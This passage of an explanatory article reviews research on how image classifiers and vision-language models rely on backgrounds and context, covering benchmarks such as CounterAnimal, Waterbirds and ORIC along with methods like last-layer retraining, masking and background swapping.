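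Testing each kind of model on groups chosen with the other kind gives a fairer estimate. ImageNet-trained models lose 7.7 to 20.3 points on the groups chosen with CLIP, and CLIP models lose 9.4 to 21.0 points on those chosen with the ResNet-50. The two kinds differ little by this measure.

Larger CLIP models were less affected. Among those trained on one collection of two billion captioned pictures, the drop shrank from 24.2 points for the smallest model to 10.6 for the largest. Adding more pictures did not consistently help, but filtering them more carefully did. One model lost 16.0 points when trained on that collection and 9.4 when trained on a more strictly filtered one.

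### Whether the background or the pose causes the drop

CounterAnimal compares different photographs, so the animals also differ between the groups. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, object that pose, viewpoint and scale change along with the background. For example, the easy flamingo photographs show the bird against water, and the hard ones show it against the sky, where it is usually flying with its neck stretched out and its wings open. A model might fail on the hard photographs because it has seen few flamingos in flight, rather than because of the background.

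To find out which of CLIP's errors came from the background, Agarwal and colleagues grouped similar patches of each image, stopped CLIP from using one group at a time, and measured how much the match between the image and CLIP's chosen label weakened. They then checked whether the patches that mattered most were on the animal or in the background.

A CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs in CounterAnimal and 46.6% of the hard ones. By one measure, the background caused 6.23% of the errors on the easy photographs and 7.26% of those on the hard ones, which accounts for little more than one point of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. In most of its errors, CLIP confused animals that look alike, such as when it labelled a jaguar as a cheetah.

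The objection about pose is a good one, but Agarwal and colleagues' method probably misses many errors that the background helped to cause, because it finds the parts of the image that support the *wrong* label. In the example of the sheep off the grass, the classifier goes wrong because grass is absent. If it then labels the sheep "dog", the patches that support "dog" are likely to be the animal's fur, so the method would count the error as one about the animal, even though the same sheep on grass would have been labelled correctly. Confusions between similar animals are where we would expect context to determine the label, because shape alone does not distinguish them.

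A better way to settle the question is to change the background, which Agarwal and colleagues also did. They selected 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including birds, reptiles and vehicles, and used an image-editing model to put the objects in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the originals. It hardly changed for three classes but fell by more than 50 points for three others.

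Since the comparison is with unedited photographs, the 23.8 points include the effect of any damage the editing did to the objects. The ImageNet-9 results suggest that such damage can be large. The editing model is much more sophisticated than a cut-and-paste program, but it may alter the object in ways that are harder to spot. The variation between classes is more informative than the average, because if the editing did similar damage to every class, it could not explain why some classes barely changed and others lost half their accuracy.

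### Asking about a different object in the same picture

A third approach keeps the same picture and changes the question. In *ORIC* (2025, revised 2026), Li, Ling and colleagues tested vision-language models that answer questions about images. They began with 50 yes-or-no questions from an existing test, POPE, each asking whether an object was in a picture. They kept each picture and its correct answer but changed the object in the question. If the answer was yes, the new object fitted the scene less well than the original, and if the answer was no, it fitted better. For a photograph of a baseball field, they replaced a question about a baseball bat with one about a vehicle, which was also there. For a rural scene with a cow, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep, neither of which was in the picture.

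The metric was macro F1, as in iWildCam, but averaged over "yes" and "no" instead of over species. A model that guessed would score about 50. GPT-5 fell from 100 on the original questions to 60.8 on the new ones, Qwen3-VL-8B from 98.0 to 58.3, and InternVL3-9B and Janus-Pro-7B from 96.0 to 58.0.

Li and colleagues write that the fall "cannot be attributed to low-level visual difficulty" because the pictures are identical. That does not follow, because the object in question is different, and a bat in a player's hands may be far easier to see than a vehicle beyond the outfield. Similarly, a model that reports a sheep in a picture of a cow may have been misled by the farm, but it may also have mistaken the cow for a sheep, a confusion that a truck would not cause.

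The size of the fall is also uncertain. With 50 questions, chance alone could easily move a score of 60 by 10 points in either direction. The original questions were unusually easy too. GPT-5 got all 50 right but scored 88.6 in a larger comparison using POPE.

The full benchmark, ORIC-Bench, has 2,000 questions about 1,000 pictures, and its scores are much less dramatic. GPT-5 scored 78.6, about 10 points below its POPE score, and Qwen3-VL-8B did best with 79.6, about 8 points below its POPE score. To find objects that were present but unexpected, Li and colleagues ranked the objects in each picture by area and kept the smaller half as candidates. They then gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the picture, asked whether each candidate would be there, and used the candidates for which it answered "no". For objects that were absent but plausible, they used CLIP to find a similar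 picture, then chose missing objects whose names matched that picture well.

Present objects in ORIC-Bench are therefore smaller than usual. Only 14% are large, compared with 37% in POPE, and 45% are small, compared with 28%. Li and colleagues report how often GPT-5 found the objects in each size band:

| Object size | Found in POPE | Found in ORIC-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.2% | 67.9% |
| Medium | 88.5% | 71.7% |
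| Large | 94.3% | 84.3% |

These figures let us estimate how much of the drop is due to size. Weighting each band by its share of the objects gives an overall rate of about 88% for POPE and 72% for ORIC-Bench, a drop of 16 points. If POPE had contained ORIC-Bench's mix of sizes, and GPT-5 had kept its POPE accuracy in each band, the rate would have been about 85%. Size would then explain about 3 of the 16 points. This may be an underestimate, because the bands are broad and objects in ORIC-Bench could be smaller within each band. They could also be more hidden or blurred. Still, size differences seem unlikely to account for the whole drop.

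In a second comparison, Li and colleagues found a somewhat smaller effect. GPT-5 found 81.5% of present objects when the researchers chose the objects at random and 71.9% when they used the procedure above. The scores of the other three vision-language models fell by 9 to 19 points. GPT-5 helped choose the questions, which raises the same worry as CLIP's role in CounterAnimal, but its score did not fall noticeably more than the others.

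Object size can't affect the results for questions about absent objects. When Li and colleagues chose the absent objects at random, GPT-5 wrongly identified 3.9% of them as present. When they chose objects that suited the picture, the figure rose to 15.6%. For the other three models, it rose from 2 or 3% to between 16 and 19%. This is better evidence that models infer objects from scenes, much as Azure's image service reported sheep on empty hills. It is not conclusive, because an object that suits a scene may also resemble something in it, as the sheep resembled the cow.

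A little training on such questions helped, mostly with absent objects. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to 600 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly said that 89.8% of absent objects were absent, up from 84.7%. But it found only 75.9% of present objects, up from 74.6%.

The newest models in these tests, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, date from 2025, so the scores may not reflect what models released in 2026 can do. A perfect score would not be a fair standard, since unexpected settings can disrupt recognition in people too.

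### Partial reliance on context

These designs have different flaws, so their results are more convincing together than any one experiment is alone. CLIP does worse with unedited photographs of polar bears on grass, which rough edges cannot explain. A cut-out bird is harder to recognise on a fish's background than on another bird's, and because the cut-out is the same, a change of pose cannot be the reason. ORIC adds less because it does not keep the object fixed, but its results are consistent with the others. Nearly all the models tested this way depend on context to some extent, including the 35 models in the study by Bersch and colleagues.

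For most objects, however, models depend only partly on the background. With random backgrounds, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 still labelled 76% of the objects in ImageNet-9 correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The CLIP model whose accuracy on polar bears fell by 27 percentage points without snow still recognised 71% of them, choosing from 1,000 labels. A model that had learned only "white landscape" would have recognised almost none of the bears without snow.

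The exceptions are mostly animals that are hard to tell from their relatives. The CLIP model that Wang and colleagues used for selection recognised 68.9% of water snakes in water and 1.2% of those on the ground. Four other CLIP models recognised 72% to 88% of water snakes in water and 9% to 51% of those on the ground. The same four models recognised 76% to 94% of polar bears on grass. Water may often decide the label for a water snake because many other snakes look like it, whereas few animals look like a polar bear. This fits the earlier calculation for the sheep, in which a missing background cue changes the answer only if the evidence from shape is too weak to make up for it.

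Training can also make a model depend almost entirely on the background. Wang and colleagues proved this for a simplified version of CLIP, assuming that the background almost always matches the label and gives a sufficiently stronger signal than the object. The model then gets at least about half of the images wrong when the background is typical of a different label.

A similar experiment used real CLIP models and pictures of nine kinds of object. During training, each kind had its own background colour about 80% of the time. Before this training, one of the models scored 69.7% when objects had their usual colours and 68.3% when they had other colours, so the colours hardly mattered. After training, it scored 95.7% with the usual colours and 0.8% with the others. Guessing would have given 11%, so the model must have been naming the objects that usually went with each colour. Captions that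 named the background colour as well as the object did not help, and accuracy with the other colours was then 0.2%.

How well a model recognises objects outside their usual context is therefore a matter of degree, and it varies even within a single model. The same CLIP model can recognise most polar bears without snow but hardly any water snakes without water, and brief further training can remove most of its ability to recognise objects on unfamiliar backgrounds.

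## What is represented inside networks that fail

Researchers cannot tell from a wrong label alone what went wrong inside the network. When a CLIP model fails to recognise a water snake on dry ground, it may not have encoded the snake, or it may have encoded it but given more weight to the missing water. The worked example of the sheep off the grass assumed that the network detected the sheep's shape but gave more weight to the missing grass. To find out what happens in real networks, researchers have to examine their representations.

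### Birds on the wrong background

Much of this work uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. The classifier has to say whether each bird is a landbird or a waterbird. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird and scene. Bird and scene match in two of the groups, which have 3,498 and 1,057 images. The other two groups have only 184 and 56. A classifier that used only the scenery would get 95% of the training images right.

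Average accuracy hides this, so researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of the dataset, then tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on scenery | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
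|---|---|---|
| Scenery matches the bird half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Scenery matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Scenery always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row had never trained on a mismatched bird, and it got more than 60% of the images in its worst group wrong. Yet with the scenery removed, it recognised about 94% of the birds, almost as many as a network trained on birds alone. It had evidently learned to tell the birds apart, because if it had treated the grey background as water and called everything a waterbird, its accuracy on landbirds would have been close to zero.

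Unlike a successful probe, this result also shows that the network uses the information. The test used the network's original last layer, so the bird must already have been contributing to the score.

The last row of the table shows that a drop in accuracy does not by itself mean a network has learned to rely on the background. That network trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned that scenery predicts the label, but its accuracy still fell to 75.2% when scenery appeared. The unfamiliar scenery lowered accuracy about as much as a 95% correlation between bird and scene did.

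Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, training networks to name the scene, with the bird as the shortcut. When bird and scene were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on full images and 92.7% on scenes without birds. These networks relied on the bird about as heavily as the others had relied on the scenery. Networks may often rely on backgrounds because they are large and easy to detect, but in this dataset either cue could become a damaging shortcut when networks were trained to name the other.

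A network can represent the bird and still misclassify the image because, as in the odds example, it roughly adds the scores for bird and scene. The score for a forest can outweigh the score for a duck, but when the forest is replaced with grey, the duck's score determines the answer.

The approximate additivity in Waterbirds suggests that the network computes bird features and scene features almost independently. The architecture does not guarantee this, because although the last layer adds up its inputs, earlier layers could have combined bird and scene so that a duck's features changed or vanished in a forest. When the network is wrong, the bird's contribution is still present but too small to outweigh the scene's.

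### Retraining the last layer

If the representation encodes the bird and the problem is in the weights, changing the weights should fix the classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a method called deep feature reweighting.

They take a network trained in the ordinary way, discard its last layer and freeze the rest. They then build a small set of images in which all four combinations of bird and scene are equally common, by keeping every held-out image of the rarest combination and randomly picking the same number from each of the others. For Waterbirds this gives about 500 images. They run each image through the frozen network and record its representation, which for a ResNet-50 is a list of 2,048 numbers.

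The researchers then train a new last layer to predict the bird from those numbers. Half the waterbirds in the images are on land and half the landbirds are on water, so scenery doesn't help the prediction, and features that respond only to scenery should get little weight. With 2,048 numbers and only 500 images, the new layer could easily fit accidents of the sample. A penalty on large weights counters this by pushing many weights to exactly zero. They also repeat the training ten times with different random selections and average the results.

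The new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO, an established method that trains the whole network with a group label for each image, reached 91.4%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the network no longer relied on a cue that usually works.

A control experiment suggests that the network had already learned about birds before it saw the 500 balanced images. When the researchers retrained every layer from scratch on those images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. The images were enough to reweight features the network already had, but far too few to create them.

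The method also worked on networks trained without any mismatched birds. Retraining the last layer on balanced images raised their worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. This retraining changed only the last layer's weights, so the mismatched birds in the balanced set played no part in forming the representation.

Tests on more varied objects gave a similar result. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to ordinary photographs from the nine classes of ImageNet-9. The network correctly classified 92% of objects against black and 86% against random backgrounds, so the random backgrounds again prevented it from recognising some objects it could recognise on their own. Retraining the last layer on randomly paired objects and backgrounds narrowed the difference, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

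Some dependence on the wrong cue lies in the layers before the last one, and a new last layer can use only the features that those frozen layers supply. One test used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When an ordinary ResNet-50 classified an image as one of those two objects, its answer matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

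### What pretraining contributes

All the Waterbirds networks described so far started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they could have learned to recognise birds before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this too, and the results considerably narrow what the main experiment shows.

When only the last layer of an ImageNet network was trained on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy reached 88.7%. Ordinary training on Waterbirds first added only about four points. Most of the information that last-layer training recovers was therefore already in the ImageNet network, and the experiment mainly shows that training with a strong shortcut does not erase it.

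Networks that started from random weights did much worse. Their worst-group accuracy was 6.9% after ordinary training and 53.9% after last-layer retraining, on a task where guessing gives 50%. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small size of Waterbirds. On CelebA, a larger collection of face photographs where the task was to tell blond hair from other hair and gender was the shortcut, retraining the last layer raised the worst-group accuracy of networks without pretraining from 39.8% to 85.0%. Pretraining therefore isn't always necessary, but the evidence from Waterbirds that a network learns the bird despite the scenery depends on it.

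A simpler test, Dominoes, uses small networks trained from random weights, with no pretraining. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is an easily learned shortcut. The bottom half determines the label and shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. The researchers trained the networks with the top half matching the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time, then trained a probe on balanced images to read the bottom half.

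When the match was 95% or 99%, the probe did almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. When the match was perfect, every network failed completely on images with mismatched halves, scoring 0% in the worst group. The probe could still identify the digits and the clothes with high accuracy, but not the cars and trucks.

The success with clothes is weak evidence that the networks had learned about clothes. Kirichenko and colleagues trained other networks only on the zeros and ones, without clothes or vehicles, and then fitted the same kind of probe. It reached 92.5% on the sevens and nines, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. Features learned for detecting strokes apparently carry enough detail for a probe to separate coats from dresses. When the correlation was perfect, only the probe for the sevens and nines clearly beat this control, at 99% against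 92%. Probes for clothes and vehicles did about as well on networks that had never trained on those images as on networks that had.

The control matters for any claim based on a probe, because a probe that finds sheep in a representation may be combining general features such as edges and woolly textures into a sheep detector that the network never had. When the match was 95% or 99%, the probes beat the control in all three versions of Dominoes, so a few exceptions to the shortcut in the training images were enough for those networks to learn the bottom half.

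The strength of the shortcut had a more gradual effect in a test with coloured digits, also without pretraining. After last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy was 93.8% when colour matched the label 80% of the time, 91.6% at 95% and 77.3% at 100%. A network trained without any such correlation got 94.5%. As the shortcut becomes more reliable, the representation of the digit seems to get worse, and no choice of last-layer weights fully makes up for it.

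### Backgrounds less and less related to the object

Bersch and colleagues studied networks trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, without a planted shortcut. Their dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, combines cut-out objects from 918 classes with backgrounds from which a program had removed the original object. They used nearly a million of these images to measure the fall in accuracy described earlier. All 35 models became less accurate as the backgrounds became less related to the objects.

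Labels are "related" here if the classifier relies on similar features to recognise them. Each label has its own list of weights in the classifier's last layer, and related labels have similar lists. Bersch and colleagues compared these lists in ten classifiers and averaged the results to rank all the other labels by how closely they are related to each label. For a hen, a background from a photograph of another bird counts as close and one from a photograph of a television as distant. The choice of measure affected the results. When the researchers instead ranked labels by their distance in a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, accuracy fell and then rose again.

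Crude pasting does not seem to explain the decline. Bersch and colleagues placed and scaled the objects without regard to the ranking. After they adjusted for position, size and the difficulty of each background and cut-out, the average fall across backgrounds shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points but remained clear in every model. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, however, accuracy tended to rise as the objects became less related. This happened more often in human settings, such as rooms and roads, than in nature.

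Bersch and colleagues looked inside vision transformers. The one they studied most closely divides an image into 196 patches and keeps a list of numbers for each. It also keeps one extra list, the summary token, which collects information from the patches. The last layer uses this token to classify the image. The researchers also applied the last layer to each patch's list and noted which of the 1,000 labels scored highest. When the network's final answer was wrong, they called the object "found but lost" if the correct label scored highest on at least 20 patches, and recorded "no detection" if it did so on fewer.

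They repeated the analysis on four other transformers, one of which averages its patches instead of using a summary token. The "no detection" rates below follow from the other figures, since every wrong answer is one of the two types.

| Model | Correct | Found but lost | No detection | Share of errors in which the object was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 57.2% | 14.1% | 28.7% | 33% |
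| ViT-S/16 | 46.3% | 5.7% | 48.0% | 11% |
| ViT-L/16 | 58.7% | 8.2% | 33.1% | 20% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 52.5% | 8.3% | 39.2% | 17% |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 (no summary token) | 51.9% | 14.9% | 33.2% | 31% |

In the main model, ViT-B/16, the correct label ranked in the top five in 98.7% of the found-but-lost errors, and it was typically second. In these images, the patches' evidence for the object kept increasing until the end of the network, but the summary token moved away from the object in the final step.

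Bersch and colleagues tried to recover the lost objects by swapping the top two labels when they had similar scores but were not closely related, and the patches supporting the runner-up formed a tighter cluster. This corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others but made 456 correct answers wrong, for a gain of 5.7 points. They chose the thresholds on the same images, so this figure is probably too high. With the same thresholds, the other four transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points.

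However, most errors in all five models were "no detection" errors, which also accounted for most of the fall in accuracy in ViT-B/16. In the images where that model made this error, an average of only 3.5 patches gave the object's label at the end of the network, compared with 142 for its clearest correct answers.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Results on Waterbirds suggest that networks that fail usually represent the object but give more weight to the background, while results on ImageNet-OOC1k suggest that they usually don't detect the object. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how researchers looked for a representation of the object.

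Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new last layer on balanced images, so it could learn which numbers in the representation carry information about the bird. Bersch and colleagues used the network's existing last layer, which had been trained on the summary token of ordinary photographs. A patch can contain information that this layer doesn't use or maps to the wrong label. Each patch also gets only its highest-scoring label, so if a patch encodes both a hen and a television, and the television scores slightly higher, the hen is not counted. The object may therefore be outweighed within each patch before the network forms its final answer, which is the Waterbirds explanation applied to single patches.

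The rankings support this reading. The correct label was in the top five in 37% of "no detection" errors, and its median rank was ninth out of 1,000. If the network had encoded nothing about the object, the correct label would usually be hundreds of places down the list, at least when the background was unrelated. "No detection" therefore means that the object left too little evidence for the last layer to pick it out patch by patch, not that the network failed to encode it.

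The tasks also differ in difficulty, because the network chooses between two broad groups of birds in Waterbirds but among 1,000 labels, including many for similar animals, in ImageNet-OOC1k. A representation that captures only "some kind of wading bird" is good enough for Waterbirds but may produce an error in ImageNet-OOC1k. An unusual background could remove the details that distinguish similar species but leave this coarse information intact.

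Poor cut-outs add to the errors in ImageNet-OOC1k, but they can't fully explain why "no detection" becomes more common as backgrounds become more distant, because the same library of objects appears on both close and distant backgrounds. An unrelated background somehow reduces the evidence that the patches give for an unchanged object. Training a balanced probe on the "no detection" images would show whether that evidence is gone or is only harder for the original last layer to use.

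### Isolating the object before classifying it

A different approach is to remove the competing evidence at the start. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues tested this with a procedure called OCCAM in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025). A separate program divides the image into regions, one for each object or stretch of background. For each region, OCCAM greys out everything else, crops the image to the region, enlarges it and passes it to CLIP. OCCAM must then select the region that contains the labelled object.

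The choice of region is critical. Rubinstein and colleagues chose it in two ways. One method used the true label and picked the region where CLIP gave that label the highest probability. The other used no labels and relied on how uncertain five CLIP models were about each region. The table compares the two methods using the same large CLIP model and masking program. UrbanCars tests recognition of car types with misleading backgrounds and nearby objects, and the images from ImageNet-D show objects with misleading backgrounds.

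| Test | No mask | Mask chosen without the label | Mask chosen with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

The paper's headline results, including the perfect score on UrbanCars, come from the last column. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge this and say they use the label-based choice to separate the quality of the masks from the problem of choosing between them. They also argue that this choice comes very close to classifying the true foreground object.

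Still, using the true label to pick a region can make a classifier look better than it is. If a picture has five regions and CLIP guesses between "landbird" and "waterbird" at random for each one, at least one region will get the correct label 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), and the procedure will pick it. CLIP's labels for real regions are not random, so the exaggeration should be much smaller, but the last column is an upper limit on what masking achieved.

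When masks were chosen without the true label, masking helped in three of the four tests and hurt on ImageNet-9. The gain on ImageNet-D is very large, but part of it may come from enlarging the object, as with the cropped camera-trap images. Rubinstein and colleagues also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that keeps the whole picture and receives the mask as an extra input. With masks chosen without the label, it improved from 23.5% to 44.7% on ImageNet-D, a smaller gain but one that doesn't depend on cropping.

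Masking also bears on the dispute over CounterAnimal, where animals on unusual backgrounds may be harder to recognise because of their pose. Before masking, the CLIP model's accuracy was 15.0 points lower on the hard photographs than on the easy ones. With everything outside the selected region greyed out, the gap was 8.8 points when the procedure chose the mask without the label and 8.5 when it used the label. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that factors other than the background account for roughly 8 to 10 points of the gap.

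On these figures, the background would account for a little over 40% of the gap. That is far more than Agarwal and colleagues' patch analysis suggested, but too little for the background to be the whole explanation. The estimate is rough, because cropping may help distant animals more than close ones, and the masking program may do worse with animals that blend into their surroundings. With AlphaCLIP, which leaves the background in view, the gap fell only slightly, from 17.0 points to 16.4 without the label and 15.2 with it.

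OCCAM shows that CLIP can often recognise an object it misses in the full picture once another program has separated the object from its surroundings. The result therefore does not show that CLIP makes this separation itself.

### Whether transformers bind patches into objects

Binding is grouping the parts of an object together and separating them from everything else. A network that binds would treat the patches showing a sheep's head, fleece and legs as parts of one thing. It would also keep two adjacent sheep separate, even though all their patches should get the same label.

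Some researchers try to build binding into a network. A common design gives the network a fixed number of "slots" and trains it so that each slot tends to represent a different object. Rubinstein and colleagues compared three such systems with two ordinary segmentation programs on artificial scenes containing 11 to 23 objects. They scored how closely each system's masks overlapped the real objects, with 100 being perfect. The best slot system scored 29.9, and the segmentation programs scored 63.8 and 69.7. Neural networks can therefore divide a picture into objects well, particularly when people have marked the outlines of objects in their training images. It is less clear how far a standard classifier does this when it is trained only to give the right label.

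The patch labels in ImageNet-OOC1k give some indirect evidence. In the clearest correct answers, an average of 142 of the 196 patches (72%) had the object's label at the end of the network. But Bersch and colleagues had limited each object to half the width and half the height of the image, so it should cover at most about a quarter of the patches, and the average object covered about a tenth of the image. Most of the patches with the object's label must therefore have shown something else.

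By that stage, the transformer is spreading its answer over the whole grid, including patches of grass or floor, so its last block doesn't show where the object is. Even in the found-but-lost cases, about 54 patches carried the object's label, more than most of the objects could have covered.

One block earlier, the evidence is more spatially organised. In 82% of the found-but-lost cases, the patches supporting the runner-up, which was often the true label, formed a tighter cluster than those supporting the network's answer, compared with about 33% of the clearest correct answers. So the network keeps some evidence for the object in one place before the final step. This is consistent with binding, but neighbouring patches could carry the same label simply because each shows feathers.

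A direct test would use a probe to predict from the representations of two patches whether they belong to the same object. The test would have to include pairs of patches from two animals of the same species side by side, since the probe could otherwise succeed by comparing labels. Success would show that the network encodes which patches belong together. To show that the network uses this information, researchers would also have to remove it and see whether recognition gets worse.

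### How a background cue spreads through the layers

If the object's label spreads to background patches, information about the background may also spread to the patches that show the object. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) traces this process in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and UrbanCars.

They ran each network on an image and on a matched version in which the object was the same but the background cue had gone. They then went back to the original image and, at one layer at a time, replaced the internal numbers at the background's location with those from the matched version. The rest of the network ran as usual. For each layer, they calculated how much of the background's effect on the score this had undone:

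share undone = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

A value near 1 means the background's influence can still be removed where it entered, while a value near 0 means replacing those numbers no longer makes much difference.

Wang and Lu found that the share undone dropped to a low level and stayed there in 86% to 93% of the cases they analysed. They call this "lock-in", and it typically began 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In most cases, the difference between the two runs had begun to spread beyond the background's location before the share undone dropped.

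The phrase "keep using visual cues after they are removed" in the paper's subtitle refers to removing a cue's traces at one location and one depth in the network. The cue itself stays in the original image. The researchers found that by the later layers, the background's influence has moved elsewhere, including to the part of the network that represents the bird's location.

In a standard vision transformer, some loss of control is inevitable because the last layer uses only the summary token, so replacing patches at the very end can't change the answer. The experiment shows how early this happens. The ResNet-50 result is more informative because that network averages over all locations just before its last layer. If the background's influence had stayed in the background locations, replacing them would have removed it even at the end, but lock-in occurred in 91% of the Waterbirds cases.

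Wang and Lu also trained a small additional network to replace the background's traces before lock-in. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 93.8%, averaged over the two kinds of network, compared with 89.8% for last-layer retraining. The method requires a mask showing where the background is, whereas the retrained classifier doesn't need a mask once it is in use.

They also measured how much the background still shifted the networks' predicted probabilities, where 0 means no influence. The ordinary networks scored 0.89, those with a retrained last layer 0.61, and those with the early replacement 0.14. By the paper's definition, one would expect an ordinary network to score 1, so these scores are safer to use as a ranking than as exact amounts. They suggest that a network with a retrained last layer can give the right label while the background still affects its confidence.

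### Separate in the representation, mixed in the image

Last-layer retraining can separate the bird from the background even when the background spreads into the bird's location, because each location in a late layer holds many numbers. Different combinations of those numbers can represent the bird and the water behind it, and a new last layer can favour one combination over the other. Similarly, two voices recorded on the same stereo tracks overlap in time, but the right weighting of the left and right channels can bring out one of them.

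By this standard, the pretrained networks in the Waterbirds experiments had a separate object representation, even when their answers followed the scenery. The evidence is that the networks' own last layers could recognise the birds against a grey background, and retrained last layers could recognise them in full scenes. Whether networks without pretraining learn the object depends on the training data. In Dominoes, a few exceptions to the shortcut were enough for the network to learn the object, but with none, it may learn no more about cars and trucks than it would from handwritten digits.

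The evidence is weakest for objects that are hard to distinguish from similar ones, where context also matters most. A network could encode "snake" separately from the ground beneath it without encoding what makes this snake a water snake. The successes with balanced probes and retrained last layers on conflicting backgrounds involve broad categories, such as landbirds and waterbirds or the nine classes of ImageNet-9. When CLIP fails to recognise a water snake on land, it is still unknown whether the finer details are missing or are outweighed by the background.

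## Experiments that change the training data

If a network relies on grass because nearly every sheep in its training photographs stands on it, changing the photographs should change what the network learns. Researchers have tried this on small datasets and on the huge web collections used to train CLIP. When recognition improves afterwards, the network may have learned to recognise the object whatever surrounds it, or the new training images may cover more settings, so that fewer test images are unfamiliar.

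### Giving rare combinations more weight

Ordinary training barely penalises mistakes on rare combinations. In Waterbirds, the average loss is roughly

0.73 × landbirds on land + 0.22 × waterbirds on water + 0.04 × landbirds on water + 0.01 × waterbirds on land

where each name stands for the average loss on that group. A network can do terribly on waterbirds on land without much effect on the total. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), a method from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the largest of the four group losses instead of this average. In practice, the training procedure keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. The 56 waterbirds on land can then count for as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

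Group DRO requires someone to suspect the background in advance and label it in every training image. The training set must also contain some mismatched birds. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) tested the method with and without these birds. With all four groups in the training set, it raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 82.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 91.4%; the figure here may be lower because Roder and Schweighofer did not use group labels to decide when to stop training. Without the mismatched birds, Group DRO scored 27.6%, below the 33.4% for ordinary training. No remaining group had a high loss when the network relied on the background, so the method had no useful group to give more weight to.

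### Making the missing combinations

Roder and Schweighofer's own method, AutoBackSwap, creates mismatched images without requiring anyone to label the backgrounds. People first mark which squares of a coarse grid contain the bird in 287 images. A second network learns from these marks to find the bird in the rest of the training set, and a generative program fills the hole that each bird leaves in its background. During training, AutoBackSwap pastes each bird onto a background from a randomly chosen class. Because the original backgrounds usually fit their birds, about half the pasted birds end up in the wrong scenery.

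The table compares worst-group accuracy for this method, the two above and an earlier one by Chang and colleagues, which also generates altered images but needs an exact outline of every bird.

| Method | What people supply besides bird labels | Some mismatched birds in training | No mismatched birds in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | Background label for every image | 82.2% | 27.6% |
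| Chang and colleagues | Outline of every bird | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | Rough position of the bird in 287 images | about 93% | about 92% |

AutoBackSwap did almost as well without mismatched birds as with them. It also worked on artificial pictures of four types of vehicle in settings such as cities and farmland. The test reversed the pairings of vehicle and setting used in training, and AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 9.5% for ordinary training.

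These results show that a network can learn to ignore the background even if no original photograph breaks the correlation. People supplied the information about which part of the picture was the bird, so the results do not show that a network can identify the bird without help. Accuracy fell only slightly when the marks included some scenery, but sharply when they left out parts of the bird, probably because pieces of waterbirds left in the backgrounds then appeared behind landbirds.

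Swapping backgrounds also puts the tested combinations into the training set. The network has then trained on waterbirds on land, so it could succeed on them because it has seen similar images. A better test of whether it had learned to recognise the bird in any setting would use scenery absent from the training images, such as a car park.

### Removing one shortcut among several

Real photographs usually contain more than one shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) found that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. They used the UrbanCars dataset, which has misleading backgrounds and nearby objects.

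This would not happen in the earlier calculation for the sheep, where the cues were independent given the label, so removing grass would leave the best weight on every other cue unchanged. But real shortcuts often occur together. Fences tend to stand in fields, so if grass is no longer informative, a fence provides some of the evidence that grass used to provide, and its best weight goes up. Training may add to the effect. Once grass no longer keeps the loss low, the network has to learn something else, and it may learn to use the fence before it learns the animal's shape.

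Swapping whole backgrounds avoids part of this problem because it removes the fence along with the grass. It would not remove a shortcut on the animal itself, such as an ear tag.

General-purpose changes to the training images can also lower worst-group accuracy. Roder and Schweighofer trained a network on images they had blended together, patched with pieces of other images and recoloured, all common ways to make classifiers more robust. When the training set contained no mismatched birds, these changes reduced worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. The researchers suspect that the changes made the network rely more on backgrounds, but they did not test this.

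### Retraining CLIP on filtered web images

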